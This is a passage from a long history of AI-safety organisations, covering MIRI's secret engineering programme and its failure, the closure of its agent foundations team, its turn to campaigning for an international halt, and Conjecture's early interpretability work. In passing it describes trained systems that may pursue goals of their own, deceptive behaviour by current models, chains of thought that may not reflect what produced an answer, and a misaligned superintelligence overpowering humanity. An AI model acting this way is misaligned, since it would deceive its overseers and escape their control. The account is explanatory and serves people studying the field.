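In the second theme, MIRI wanted AI systems with parts that people could read, without going back to handwritten rules. Early AI programs reasoned with rules like "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis". Anyone can read such a rule, but nobody managed to write enough of them to make a program see or speak well. Neural networks do both, but a single weight usually means nothing on its own.

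In the discussion of Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Charlie Steiner doubted that any choice of method could keep a system simple. He argued that a system that recognizes cats has to be complicated because telling cats from other things is complicated. He thought a designer might still organize the complexity into units about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them. Another commenter, John Maxwell, complained that MIRI used "optimization" in two senses. Machine learning researchers mean finding the highest or lowest value of a function, whereas MIRI sometimes meant an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. The methods for the two are often quite different, so outsiders could not be sure what MIRI hoped to replace.

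MIRI wrote much of its software in Haskell, a programming language in which every part of a program has a type, a label for what the part takes in and gives back. The compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, rejects a program whose types do not fit together. Type theory, the mathematics behind this, allows types that express much more. For example, a function that returns the first item of a list can require a list with at least one item, so the compiler rejects a program that might pass it an empty list. A sufficiently detailed type amounts to a theorem, and a program of that type amounts to a proof of that theorem.

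Engineers could therefore get quick, clear feedback on whether their code passed the type checker or whether they had a proof. But a compiler can check only what someone has written as a type, and nobody knows how to write "pursues what its developers intend" that way. One question MIRI offered to job applicants was whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimization happens inside an optimizer. An answer might let developers guarantee that a component does its small job without also running its own search.

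The ideas came from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had started on a predecessor around 2015. MIRI did not expect its methods to beat machine learning on speed or efficiency, or to handle tasks like sorting cat pictures any time soon. It hoped to learn enough about alignment to teach AI developers in time. This would have worked only if developers accepted a less efficient method or the lessons also applied to ordinary neural networks.

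In December 2017, MIRI (2017) set a goal of hiring about ten new research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. The first engineers included Jesse Liptrap, who had spent four years on Google's Knowledge Graph, and Nick Tarleton, who had been lead architect at a search startup. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, joined in 2018. MIRI warned donors that "experiment" means "most things tried don't work".

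MIRI is not known to have released any designs, code or experimental results from the program. Outsiders cannot tell which replacements for gradient descent its researchers tried, how far they developed each one, or how many people worked on them. Even the examples MIRI gave of its progress were abstract. In 2019, Soares said he was encouraged by moments such as noticing that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems, which he did not name.

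### Reasons for keeping quiet

MIRI kept only the exploratory work private until at least late 2017. In 2018 it began keeping most of its research private, and Soares explained the decision at length. He said he was describing how he thought about it and did not expect to convince everyone.

MIRI kept its research private partly for speed, since researchers who do not have to write papers or defend their intuitions to a wide audience have more time to think. A year and a half earlier, MIRI had written that writing up results was often worth the time because of what researchers gained from the writing and the papers, but Soares now thought focus mattered more. He compared MIRI to startups that work in secret before they launch.

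Soares put more weight on freedom of thought. MIRI's researchers knew that an idea about alignment might also help someone build more powerful AI, and he reported that many of them, himself included, shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through. Researchers said they thought more freely and their brainstorming went further at MIRI retreats where nobody would share anything outside. David Manheim recognized the problem from biosecurity, where researchers avoid discussing threats in public because doing so might give someone ideas. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own accounts of their thinking, which show that they felt freer but not that their ideas were better.

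Soares used two examples to explain why MIRI feared its research might advance AI capabilities. The first was interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single rounded number. For a number between 2 and 3, the computer might report that the square root lies between 1.41 and 1.74. This guarantees a limit on the error but does not make the calculation faster. If MIRI's discoveries were of this kind, publishing them would be safe and useful. The second was probability theory, which cannot recognize a cat by itself but was central to the development of machine learning. Discoveries of that kind might help everyone build stronger AI, and MIRI could not tell in advance which kind it would make.

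MIRI's two arguments for secrecy, this fear and the need for speed, were strongest in different futures. Speed mattered most if AGI was close, but Soares acknowledged that the danger was smaller in that case, because other people would have little time to turn a new theory into more powerful systems. He gave a fair reason for caution, which was that MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left and he did not want a policy that was safe only if little time remained.

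Soares also thought outsiders would lose little by not seeing the research. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and most people who read MIRI's papers misunderstood why it had written them. He compared MIRI's current work to Faraday's laboratory notes, which most scientists could safely ignore. This is consistent with his worry about capabilities, because an idea that is useless today can be dangerous in ten years.

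The best argument for the policy was that MIRI could always publish a result later, but could not make a published result secret again. Soares conceded that waiting would give other researchers less time to build on a result and might lead them to waste effort rediscovering it. In 2018 TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems that limit their own impact, was frustrated that he might duplicate MIRI's insights about a new kind of optimization, though he thought the policy could still be right.

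### Predicted costs and what followed

MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get feedback, help or work with people elsewhere, and raise money. It also expected keeping secrets to cause social and practical problems. It planned to work hard on recruitment, was not very worried about slowing down researchers elsewhere, and expected to bear the other disadvantages more or less in full.

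Recruitment went fairly well. MIRI ran eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018, each four and a half days long with all expenses paid, and most of its hires and job trials came from this series. MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff by December 2019, with a ninth about to start. That was close to the target of ten, but these figures do not show how well MIRI could judge applicants who had never seen the work they would be doing. Donald Hobson had raised a related concern in 2018, that people who might join MIRI in five years learned the field by reading its papers and would now have fewer to read.

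Secrecy's effect on funding is less clear. MIRI's year-end fundraiser brought in $951,000 in 2018 but only about $601,000 in 2019, against a goal of $1 million, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020). Secrecy may have put some donors off, but the fundraisers also depended on cryptocurrency prices and matching schemes. In 2019 donors had 14 seconds to claim a share of Facebook's $7 million matching pool. MIRI's total income rose from about $5.1 million in 2018 to about $6.4 million for 2020 as of that December, when it decided not to hold a formal fundraiser.

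But the money came from fewer sources. Open Philanthropy provided about 27% of MIRI's income in 2018 and about 69% in 2020. A large funder can ask questions in private and rely on people it trusts, while someone giving $500 has only the published work and MIRI's reputation to go on. If secrecy hurt fundraising, it probably did so among small donors, and a few large grants more than offset the loss.

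Secrecy also made MIRI's progress harder to measure, which MIRI had not predicted. Before 2019, it published forecasts of its progress in each area of agent foundations and later graded itself on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). For 2018, Scott Garrabrant forecast a 3 for both decision theory and embedded world-models, but the published work received a 2 and a 1, respectively. More of the research had stayed private than he expected, so MIRI said the grades were a poor guide to its overall progress. It then stopped making forecasts because it could not predict what it would disclose. The forecasts had been an unusually honest way to report on basic research, and MIRI offered nothing comparable for the new program.

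The lack of outside feedback probably hurt the research more than any other effect of the secrecy, though almost no public evidence shows how much. A mathematician who publishes a flawed argument may hear about the flaw within days, but MIRI's researchers had only one another to check their work, and they shared many assumptions. Kmett later wrote that some of what he wanted to do did not seem to work in private, because he needed much more feedback from outside. He helped on private projects when they came close to something he knew about, and otherwise had a peripheral role in the program. He also said he had enjoyed working with MIRI and that Soares gave him a great deal of freedom.

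### Secrecy among colleagues

Soares had presented the policy partly as a way to share more inside MIRI, since researchers could tell one another about an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. But Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and proposed the quantilizer, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) that many colleagues had secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. She said that she and other researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that they had a secret project. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when AGI might arrive.

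This testimony comes only from Taylor, who left before MIRI announced its 2018 policy, so it cannot show how the rules worked later. Other people disputed much of her wider account of life around MIRI. Soares replied that he thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but said he felt misunderstood on some points. His main example concerned a plan for using advanced AI, and he did not discuss the rule against asking.

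If Taylor remembered the rule correctly, it worked against one of the policy's main benefits. A researcher stuck on a problem would not have found out that a colleague had solved it unless an executive noticed the connection. Similar rules can make sense at intelligence agencies and military contractors, which have them to protect specific information from known adversaries. But MIRI was trying to clear up its own confusion, which usually takes a lot of talking. A milder rule could have let researchers say that they had a secret project without saying what it was.

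In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor made the more general criticism that the information needed to judge whether the secrecy was necessary was itself secret. This applied to staff without access to a project, and even more to donors. MIRI could have reduced the problem by showing the work in confidence to a few independent experts. There is no public sign that it did, though a private review might not have left one.

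### Researchers who stayed public

MIRI made one exception to the policy for Evan Hubinger, who joined in late 2019 to work on inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a trained system pursues the goal it was trained for. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, he announced that his research would stay public by default and that MIRI had agreed this was a reasonable exception. He thought alignment research depended on collaboration with other groups, including Ought and OpenAI, and he planned to check his results for possible harm before releasing them.

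In a comment on this announcement, Soares described a looser policy than the one Taylor remembered. He wrote that if everyone on a project thought the work should obviously be public, it should be made public without much bureaucracy. He wanted to protect unsure researchers from pressure to publish too early, not to overrule their considered decisions. Both accounts may be accurate, since they describe MIRI at times more than two years apart.

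"Risks from Learned Optimization", which Hubinger wrote with Garrabrant and others, was published in 2019, and MIRI was extremely pleased with the research and discussion it prompted elsewhere. The paper dealt with the same danger that had led MIRI to look for a replacement for gradient descent, that training may produce a system with goals of its own. Its good reception weakens Soares's claim that outsiders got little from MIRI's early and incomplete ideas. It does not prove that MIRI should have published the secret work too, because describing a danger reveals less than describing a new way to build AI.

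### From steady progress to failure

MIRI became less confident each year, while its spending roughly doubled. The spending figures cover the whole organization because MIRI did not report the cost of the new research separately.

| Year | MIRI's total spending | MIRI's verdict on the new research |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Just over $3.75 million | "Steady and significant" progress, but significantly slower than it would like |
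| 2019 | About $6 million | "Steady progress", slower than expected, with disappointing concrete results |
| 2020 | Slightly above $7.4 million | "Largely failed" |

MIRI partly blamed its 2018 delays on the usual difficulties of developing software. In December 2019, Soares gave a different explanation. He wrote that he felt less confused every week, but was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion and repairing his frameworks. He had expected exciting results sooner, and he still expected them "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

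Feeling less confused is a poor measure of progress, since people can feel that way while moving toward a dead end. Soares partly guarded against this by saying that he expected exciting results on central alignment problems to follow. When they did not arrive within a year, he publicly acknowledged that the research had fallen short of his expectations. If he had reported only that confusion was still decreasing, the program could have continued for years.

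The *December 2020 Newsletter* announced that MIRI had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back. In a longer statement the same month, MIRI explained that it had been moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others turned to new experiments. The leaders had not become more hopeful about other groups' approaches, and did not expect their next plans to resemble what was popular elsewhere.

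### Three explanations

Soares did not know why the program had failed. He thought MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the problem might be inherently hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. The cause would affect whether other researchers should try again.

An invented example shows what evidence could distinguish a poor implementation, a hard problem and a wrong theory. Suppose the theory predicted that a program made of small typed parts could learn to recognize handwritten digits while every part stayed readable. If the program kept crashing or ran too slowly to learn anything, MIRI might have implemented a good idea badly, and better engineers should try again. If it learned to tell 0 from 1 but each further digit took several times as much work as the last, the problem was probably hard, and only a much larger effort could succeed. If it learned all ten digits but nobody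 could read its parts, the theory was wrong.

Outsiders cannot tell whether MIRI's research suffered from a mistaken theory, bad implementation or inherent difficulty, because all three would have led to the same announcement. Publication would have helped most with a mistaken theory, since one counterexample can refute a clearly stated claim. To find bad implementation, other people would have needed the code and perhaps time to rebuild it. Inherent difficulty is the hardest to establish, even after full publication, because it becomes convincing only after several capable teams have tried and failed. Soares had access to all the results and still could not decide, so publishing them might not have settled the question, but it would have let people who did not share MIRI's assumptions try.

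The trouble with software that MIRI reported in 2018 could have come from bad implementation or a hard problem. By 2019, Soares was losing time mainly to conceptual confusion, which better programmers could not have fixed, so bad implementation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 2020, he and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory and thought someone might rescue the projects by finding mistakes in how MIRI had carried them out. They knew the work best, but they had also spent years on it, which tends to make people blame the execution before the idea.

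### What outsiders can learn

The failure is some evidence that replacing gradient descent is hard, but how much depends on what a person believed about MIRI beforehand. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that a small team could find a replacement within a few years, and a 50% chance that MIRI would succeed if so. After the failure, the first figure should fall to

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90) ≈ 5%

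If the same person had given MIRI only a 20% chance of success, the figure would fall to about 8%. Someone who never expected MIRI to succeed therefore learns very little from its failure.

No one can apply the lesson to a particular method, either. An engineer with an idea for a more readable alternative to gradient descent does not know whether MIRI tried it, found a fatal flaw in it or never thought of it. A published list of the approaches MIRI gave up on, with a paragraph on each, could have saved later researchers a good deal of work. Some entries might have been dangerous to release, but a method that failed for a clear reason is usually safer to describe than one that worked.

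MIRI is not known to have published such a list or any results of the program since 2020. It said in December 2020 that some of its insights might survive in later plans in another form, but it has not publicly identified any that did. Soares's promised paper on trusting a successor is not known to have appeared either. In its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI described its other recent public results on agent foundations as relatively small compared with that paper.

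## MIRI closes its agent foundations team and turns to policy

After its leaders lost hope in the engineering research in 2020, MIRI had no main plan. It continued some of the old research, helped set up a co-working space for other safety groups such as Redwood Research, and talked with alignment researchers who disagreed with it. At the end of 2022 it had 11 people on its payroll.

### Two years of searching

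In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI published a series of dialogues between its own and other researchers, and in June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster. A main reason was that alignment has to work the first time it matters. Engineers can study a collapsed bridge and build a better one, but nobody would get a second attempt if an AI system powerful enough to overpower humanity turned out to be misaligned. Yudkowsky also thought there was a time limit, because if one developer held back, another would soon build the same thing.

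This argument depends on how much developers can learn from weaker systems. If next year's model has much the same faults as this year's, they get plenty of practice before the attempt that counts, but that practice is much less useful if new abilities bring new kinds of faults. Yudkowsky expected new faults, while researchers who test and correct current models are relying on many of their lessons applying to later ones.

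In November 2021 MIRI also launched a smaller experiment with language models, the Visible Thoughts Project. It offered $200,000 in prizes for the first parts of a dataset of stories and another $1 million for anyone who could produce it at scale. Each story would be written like a text adventure, in which a player types an action and a game master describes what happens. The writers would also record the game master's thoughts. If the player walked into a cellar, for example, they might write that the torch went out two scenes ago, so the player cannot see the door. MIRI hoped that a model trained on such stories would write out its thoughts before each reply, and that people could change the reply by editing the thoughts.

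MIRI later stopped offering the prizes and has not announced a model trained on the data. The question was worth asking in 2021. Reasoning models now write out long chains of thought, but people still cannot assume that the text shows what produced the answer.

### The argument for a halt

In 2023 MIRI's leaders became more pessimistic about research and more hopeful about politics. GPT-4 was better than some of them had expected, which suggested that little time was left. But the public and politicians took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and his article was the most-read page on the magazine's site for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Malo Bourgon,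 who became MIRI's chief executive that autumn, attended a Senate forum that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

Bourgon announced the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI would put policy first, use communications to support it, and probably give research a lower priority than both. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) has a short version of the reasoning, which comes down to three steps:

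1. Alignment research will very probably not be finished before someone builds smarter-than-human AI.
2. Opinion has moved far enough that governments might now act.
3. An international agreement to halt progress toward such AI is therefore the least unlikely way to avoid extinction.

Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

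MIRI's own experience supports the first step. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast put AGI nine years away. MIRI had already spent ten years on agent foundations without finding a way to align a real system, so another decade at that pace was unlikely to be enough. This is weaker evidence about other groups' methods. Bourgon extended the conclusion to them by arguing that most of the field worked on side issues or assumed the hard part away, which is the point other researchers dispute.

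There is still no agreed solution. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over what he saw as an irresponsible race toward superintelligence. According to the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, the company's alignment lead echoed his concerns and admitted that Anthropic had no clear way to align superintelligent systems. But concluding that extinction is likely also requires the claim that partial methods will fail badly.

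There is also evidence for the second step, mostly from surveys. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute found that 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligent AI, a figure that activists quote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that 50,000 people, including leading AI scientists, signed a call for a moratorium on superintelligence in October 2025. A poll released with that call found that 64% of Americans wanted work on superintelligence halted until it was proven safe. However, people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and these figures do not show how many would change their vote over AI or accept slower economic growth.

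The third step has a gap. Even if a halt is more likely than a research breakthrough, MIRI may not be the right group to work on it. Suppose alignment research has a 1% chance of succeeding in time and a halt has a 3% chance. If MIRI's staff could raise the first figure to 1.2% by doing research, or the second to 3.1% by campaigning, they should do research, because it would make more difference. MIRI answered that it had long experience of spreading these ideas, and that few scientists were telling policymakers plainly how bad the situation was, while many more people were already working on alignment.

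Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed in a note that Bourgon published with the announcement. She accepted that pushing for regulation could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium and long term. She wanted to hire more people for experiments and to direct research toward regulation, for example by working out which measurements a safety standard should use. She wrote that government science advisers and decision-makers at AI companies needed technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. She expected more from influencing the companies than from substantial regulation within one to three years.

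Nearly three years later, governments have not agreed to a halt, so her caution about regulation was justified. Whether her alternative would have done better is less clear. MIRI adopted part of it by setting up a technical governance team, but also spent heavily on the public arguments she had ranked lower.

### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI announced in June 2024 that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they increasingly doubted that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or becoming its fiscal sponsor before deciding to part ways. Under fiscal sponsorship, MIRI would have handled the legal and financial side while the team used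 money given specifically for its work.

In August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He said he had spent much of his research time that year on the discussions that led to the closure, and later on applying for grants and jobs. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing. He planned to continue his research on when one intelligence can trust another, and he opened a Patreon page where readers could pay him directly. That research led to the 2025 work on tiling.

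Demski's highest Patreon tier was $50 a month. One commenter calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at that level to earn a salary and urged him to offer tiers of up to $5,000. Someone soon signed up for $500. Demski did not expect Patreon to become his main income, but he preferred it to regularly justifying his work in grant applications.

The others' funding is less well documented. An outsider advising the team that summer expected to find fiscal sponsorship for most of them, probably through an umbrella organization for individual researchers. The team had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda. The adviser had first thought the closure was a bad mistake and drafted an open letter against it, arguing that the theory should be ready for when AI could help with the research. After talking to the team, the adviser decided that the researchers would be better off raising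 their own money than staying in an organization that had little hope for their work.

Demski felt burned out by MIRI's highly secret research and had never been clear about how it was supposed to help. If MIRI found something good enough, "something would happen", but he did not know what. Unlike some colleagues, he thought the lack of outside feedback slowed the research significantly. Kmett, who also worked at MIRI, had made a similar complaint about needing more feedback.

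MIRI said it closed the team because too little time was left for the research. It still had money, and expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. Staff members continued to speak well of the research. In late 2025, MIRI's Duncan Sabien, speaking for himself, called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and said its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

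Lack of time does not fully explain the closure, because MIRI was now campaigning for a halt that would give researchers many more years. If it had believed that agent foundations needed only time, it would have had good reason to keep the team ready. When a reader of the announcement asked why it had not, Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, although he thought its existence was good on balance. MIRI still sponsored a little alignment research of other kinds.

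Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted people to use the extra years to find ways to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and then let the smarter people solve alignment. One critic of the idea pointed out that such technology was probably many decades away, so the halt would have to be very long. The closure therefore reflects a belief that this research was unlikely to succeed, even with more time, rather than a discovery that its theorems were wrong or its questions pointless.

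### A plan for stopping AI

MIRI's technical governance team studies how governments could enforce a halt. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), compares four futures. Governments could leave AI development much as it is today, the United States could build advanced AI in a national project and use it to take control of AI worldwide, or rival countries could hold one another back by threatening sabotage. The team found the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all three. It preferred a fourth, in which countries build the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI projects, called an "off switch", and then use it to halt development.

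The plan relies heavily on monitoring computer chips. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which inspectors can count far more easily than they can monitor ideas. MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026) adds limits on publishing better algorithms and efforts to steer key researchers toward safer work.

Restricting chips alone would not be enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose superintelligence needs a thousand times more computation today than an agreement allows. If better algorithms halve the requirement every year, it falls to the permitted level in about ten years, because 2^10 is 1,024. If the agreement slows each halving to three years, it takes about thirty. A long halt would therefore have to restrict research as well as hardware, and research is much harder to inspect.

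Scher, Abecassis and colleagues turned the plan into a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe AI. The draft answers the common objection that nobody can say what a halt would involve, but it doesn't show that governments would sign. MIRI thinks an off switch built through international cooperation would make war less likely, but war could become more likely if a few countries tried to impose one on an unwilling rival. In October 2026 MIRI updated a memo that collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures in favor of cooperation on AI. The statements are encouraging, but a government willing to talk may still refuse to let foreigners monitor its data centers.

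The team has found an audience among specialists. In *Import AI 421*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told his readers about its work on the tools needed to slow or stop AI, writing that "MIRI enumerates the option space". In 2024 and 2025 the team took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI, and in late 2025 Aaron Scher spoke to a scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General. In summer 2026 the team ran a fellowship for new governance researchers, according to Scher, and it had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference.

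### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with methods at all like today's, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI had already published a similar case online for free in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). *The Problem* argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that such a system would be lethal. It also argues that only an aggressive response by governments can prevent this.

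The book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. MIRI gave no sales figure and expected no net income from the book. The *New Yorker* and Audible named it one of the best books of the year, and MIRI (2025) lists admirers including the economist Ben Bernanke, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Their praise shows that the argument can appeal to people across political lines, though few of them are AI experts.

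Clara Collier reviewed the book harshly in *Asterisk* magazine. She found it less coherent than Yudkowsky's earlier writing, with examples that did not quite make sense, and said that neither author could change his mind in response to evidence. MIRI's conclusion had stayed the same since 2008, when Yudkowsky imagined AI that programmers would write by hand. Modern systems learn from text that people wrote, and Collier thought they might absorb human values and ways of thinking from it.

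Sabien replied that the conclusion never depended on how developers built the system. He argued that any AI able to end wars or greatly extend human life would be very hard to make safe, and that neural networks make this even harder because nobody designs or understands their inner workings. He added that the book's online supplement discusses human text at length.

Sabien is right that a model can learn to describe human values well without acting on them. But if MIRI counts deceptive behavior by current models as evidence for its view, it should also count good behavior as some evidence against it. Collier's objection is a reason to doubt the near certainty in the book's title, though it does not show that the danger is small.

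MIRI said in late 2025 that several members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, and that conversations with policymakers had become more productive. These are MIRI's own reports, and politicians have little reason to tell an author that a book did not influence them.

### Donors return

In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It had enough money for 15 months and wanted enough for 24, so it set a target of $6 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, added $1.6 million in matching funds. This was MIRI's most successful fundraiser, though it reached only 57% of the target. More than half of the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money from individuals.

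MIRI received two larger gifts in early 2026, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Moskovitz, whose foundation had provided most of Open Philanthropy's money. His gift made up about 61% of the $16.3 million from the fundraiser and the two gifts. MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled. It kept the support of wealthy donors after changing strategy and attracted some smaller ones with its new message, but it still depended heavily on a few people.

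About seven people worked full time on communications in late 2025, counting Soares and Yudkowsky, and MIRI planned to hire more. MIRI had trouble showing what their work achieved. When a reader of the fundraising appeal asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets, Sabien answered that MIRI mainly wanted donors who would fund many experiments, including ones that were hard to justify in advance. When asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell, he named the agent foundations team and the book. He also defended a research push of 2020 and 2021 as the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. He gave no measure of what the book had achieved. Advocacy can be worth funding without such a measure, but donors then have to rely mostly on their trust in the staff.

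### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

During 2026 MIRI tried to reach people who did not already worry about extinction. In spring it started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reports that Soares took part in a public debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended it by supporting a treaty to ban superintelligence. In April, Senator Bernie Sanders held an online forum on the threat from AI. He said the Senate had not seriously discussed the danger and called for international cooperation like that on nuclear weapons.

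AI companies were changing their position too. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause developing the most advanced AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system that could slow development. The companies faced a prisoner's dilemma because each might prefer that all of them slow down, but any company that did so alone would fall behind.

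These calls make MIRI's choice in 2023 look better than it did at the time. MIRI said then that only coordination between governments would be enough, and many people building AI now agreed that they could not stop by themselves. MIRI can claim only part of the credit for the new mood, which Axios attributed mainly to a summer of rapid and unsettling advances in AI. Those advances would have alarmed people even if MIRI had not published a book.

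The companies were also asking for much less than MIRI, which wanted a halt until researchers had solved alignment. The companies wanted only an option to pause for a while, and some politicians doubted that they were sincere even about that. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that no government yet required.

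MIRI now writes on its website that its past efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone solves alignment. In the autumn Scher published a statement of MIRI's policy position, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed. Soares, now MIRI's president, remained pessimistic. He told *Fortune* that he had not paid into his retirement account for a decade, and he thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

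## Conjecture and cognitive emulation

Leahy moved from technical alignment research to a campaign against building superintelligence in four years, a change that took MIRI about twenty. His company, Conjecture, spent 2022 on several lines of research and concluded that most had not helped. In February 2023 it announced cognitive emulation (CoEm) as its new main proposal.

### The first eight months

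Conjecture first tried to work out how neural networks store information. A neuron, a single unit of the network, often responds to unrelated things, such as cats and the fronts of cars, so researchers can learn little from its activity alone. Conjecture's team instead looked at patterns across many neurons. In many networks, a neuron stays off until its input passes a threshold, then its output rises in a straight line. Each input therefore switches some neurons on and leaves the others off. All the inputs that produce the same on-off pattern form a flat-sided region, called a polytope, within which the whole network follows one linear formula. Three neurons allow at most eight patterns, and a large network allows vastly more.

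According to Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), polytopes mixed unrelated meanings less than neurons did. But the team could not say how to use them to interpret a network, and Conjecture judged their practical value negligible. It also thought it had spent too long polishing its polytope paper.

Another group at Conjecture studied language models as simulators. A model trained to continue all kinds of text can continue a Victorian doctor's letter as the doctor would have written it. On this view, the doctor is one of many characters the model can simulate, and the doctor's goals are little evidence of whether the model has goals of its own. The essay presenting this idea was popular, but experienced alignment researchers told Conjecture that it did not help them. In a later essay in the series, Conjecture claimed that training on human feedback caused models to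 keep giving nearly the same answer. It then had to add a correction, because OpenAI had not trained the model in question that way.

Conjecture also adopted a binding policy that required employees to keep "infohazards" within limited groups. An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread, such as a way to make models more powerful. Conjecture published the policy so that others could hold the company to it or copy it. Many people praised it, but by November 2022 no other organization had publicly adopted anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. Unlike MIRI, Conjecture still published much of its work, so outsiders had more of it to evaluate.

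Conjecture wrote that "most of our efforts to date have not made meaningful progress" on alignment. It said that its essays on the philosophy of alignment had described the hard problem without making it easier, and that Refine, its incubator for independent researchers, had fallen short. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, praised Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) for distinguishing between work they were pleased with and progress on alignment.

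Conjecture blamed fundraising for some of its slow progress. Its senior staff spent much longer than expected seeking money from the usual alignment funders, and for a few months the company shaped its research so that funders could easily understand it. It later considered this a mistake and wished it had built products and approached venture capitalists sooner. The retrospective came out twelve days after FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Conjecture's investor Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt. Conjecture wrote that money for alignment had been scarce even before that. It still believed that the field needed many different approaches, but with limited funds it decided to concentrate on one agenda.

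### A result from the abandoned work

In November 2022, Conjecture still expected interpretability to be part of that agenda. Its researchers had switched to shorter experiments and said they had learned more in two months than in the previous six. One result was early work on sparse autoencoders, a more practical way to address the same problem as polytopes.

A network can store more concepts than it has neurons if only a few concepts are active at a time. Two neurons can store three concepts, for example, by giving each its own combination of activity in the two. Each neuron then responds to several concepts, and neither makes sense alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to recover the concepts. It turns the neurons' activity, x, into a longer list of features, f₁ to fₘ, none of them negative, and then uses the features to rebuild the activity as x̂. Training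 lowers

|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The network therefore learns to represent each input with a few features, and people can often tell what a feature stands for.

In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), a former Conjecture researcher lists "helped start the SAE [sparse autoencoder] boom" as an achievement of those years. That is a self-assessment, but Anthropic and other groups did adopt the method widely from 2023 on. By then Conjecture had turned away from interpretability. Eight months was probably too short to judge the work, though sparse autoencoders still have not met Conjecture's own standard, since nobody has used them to solve alignment.

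### What cognitive emulation meant

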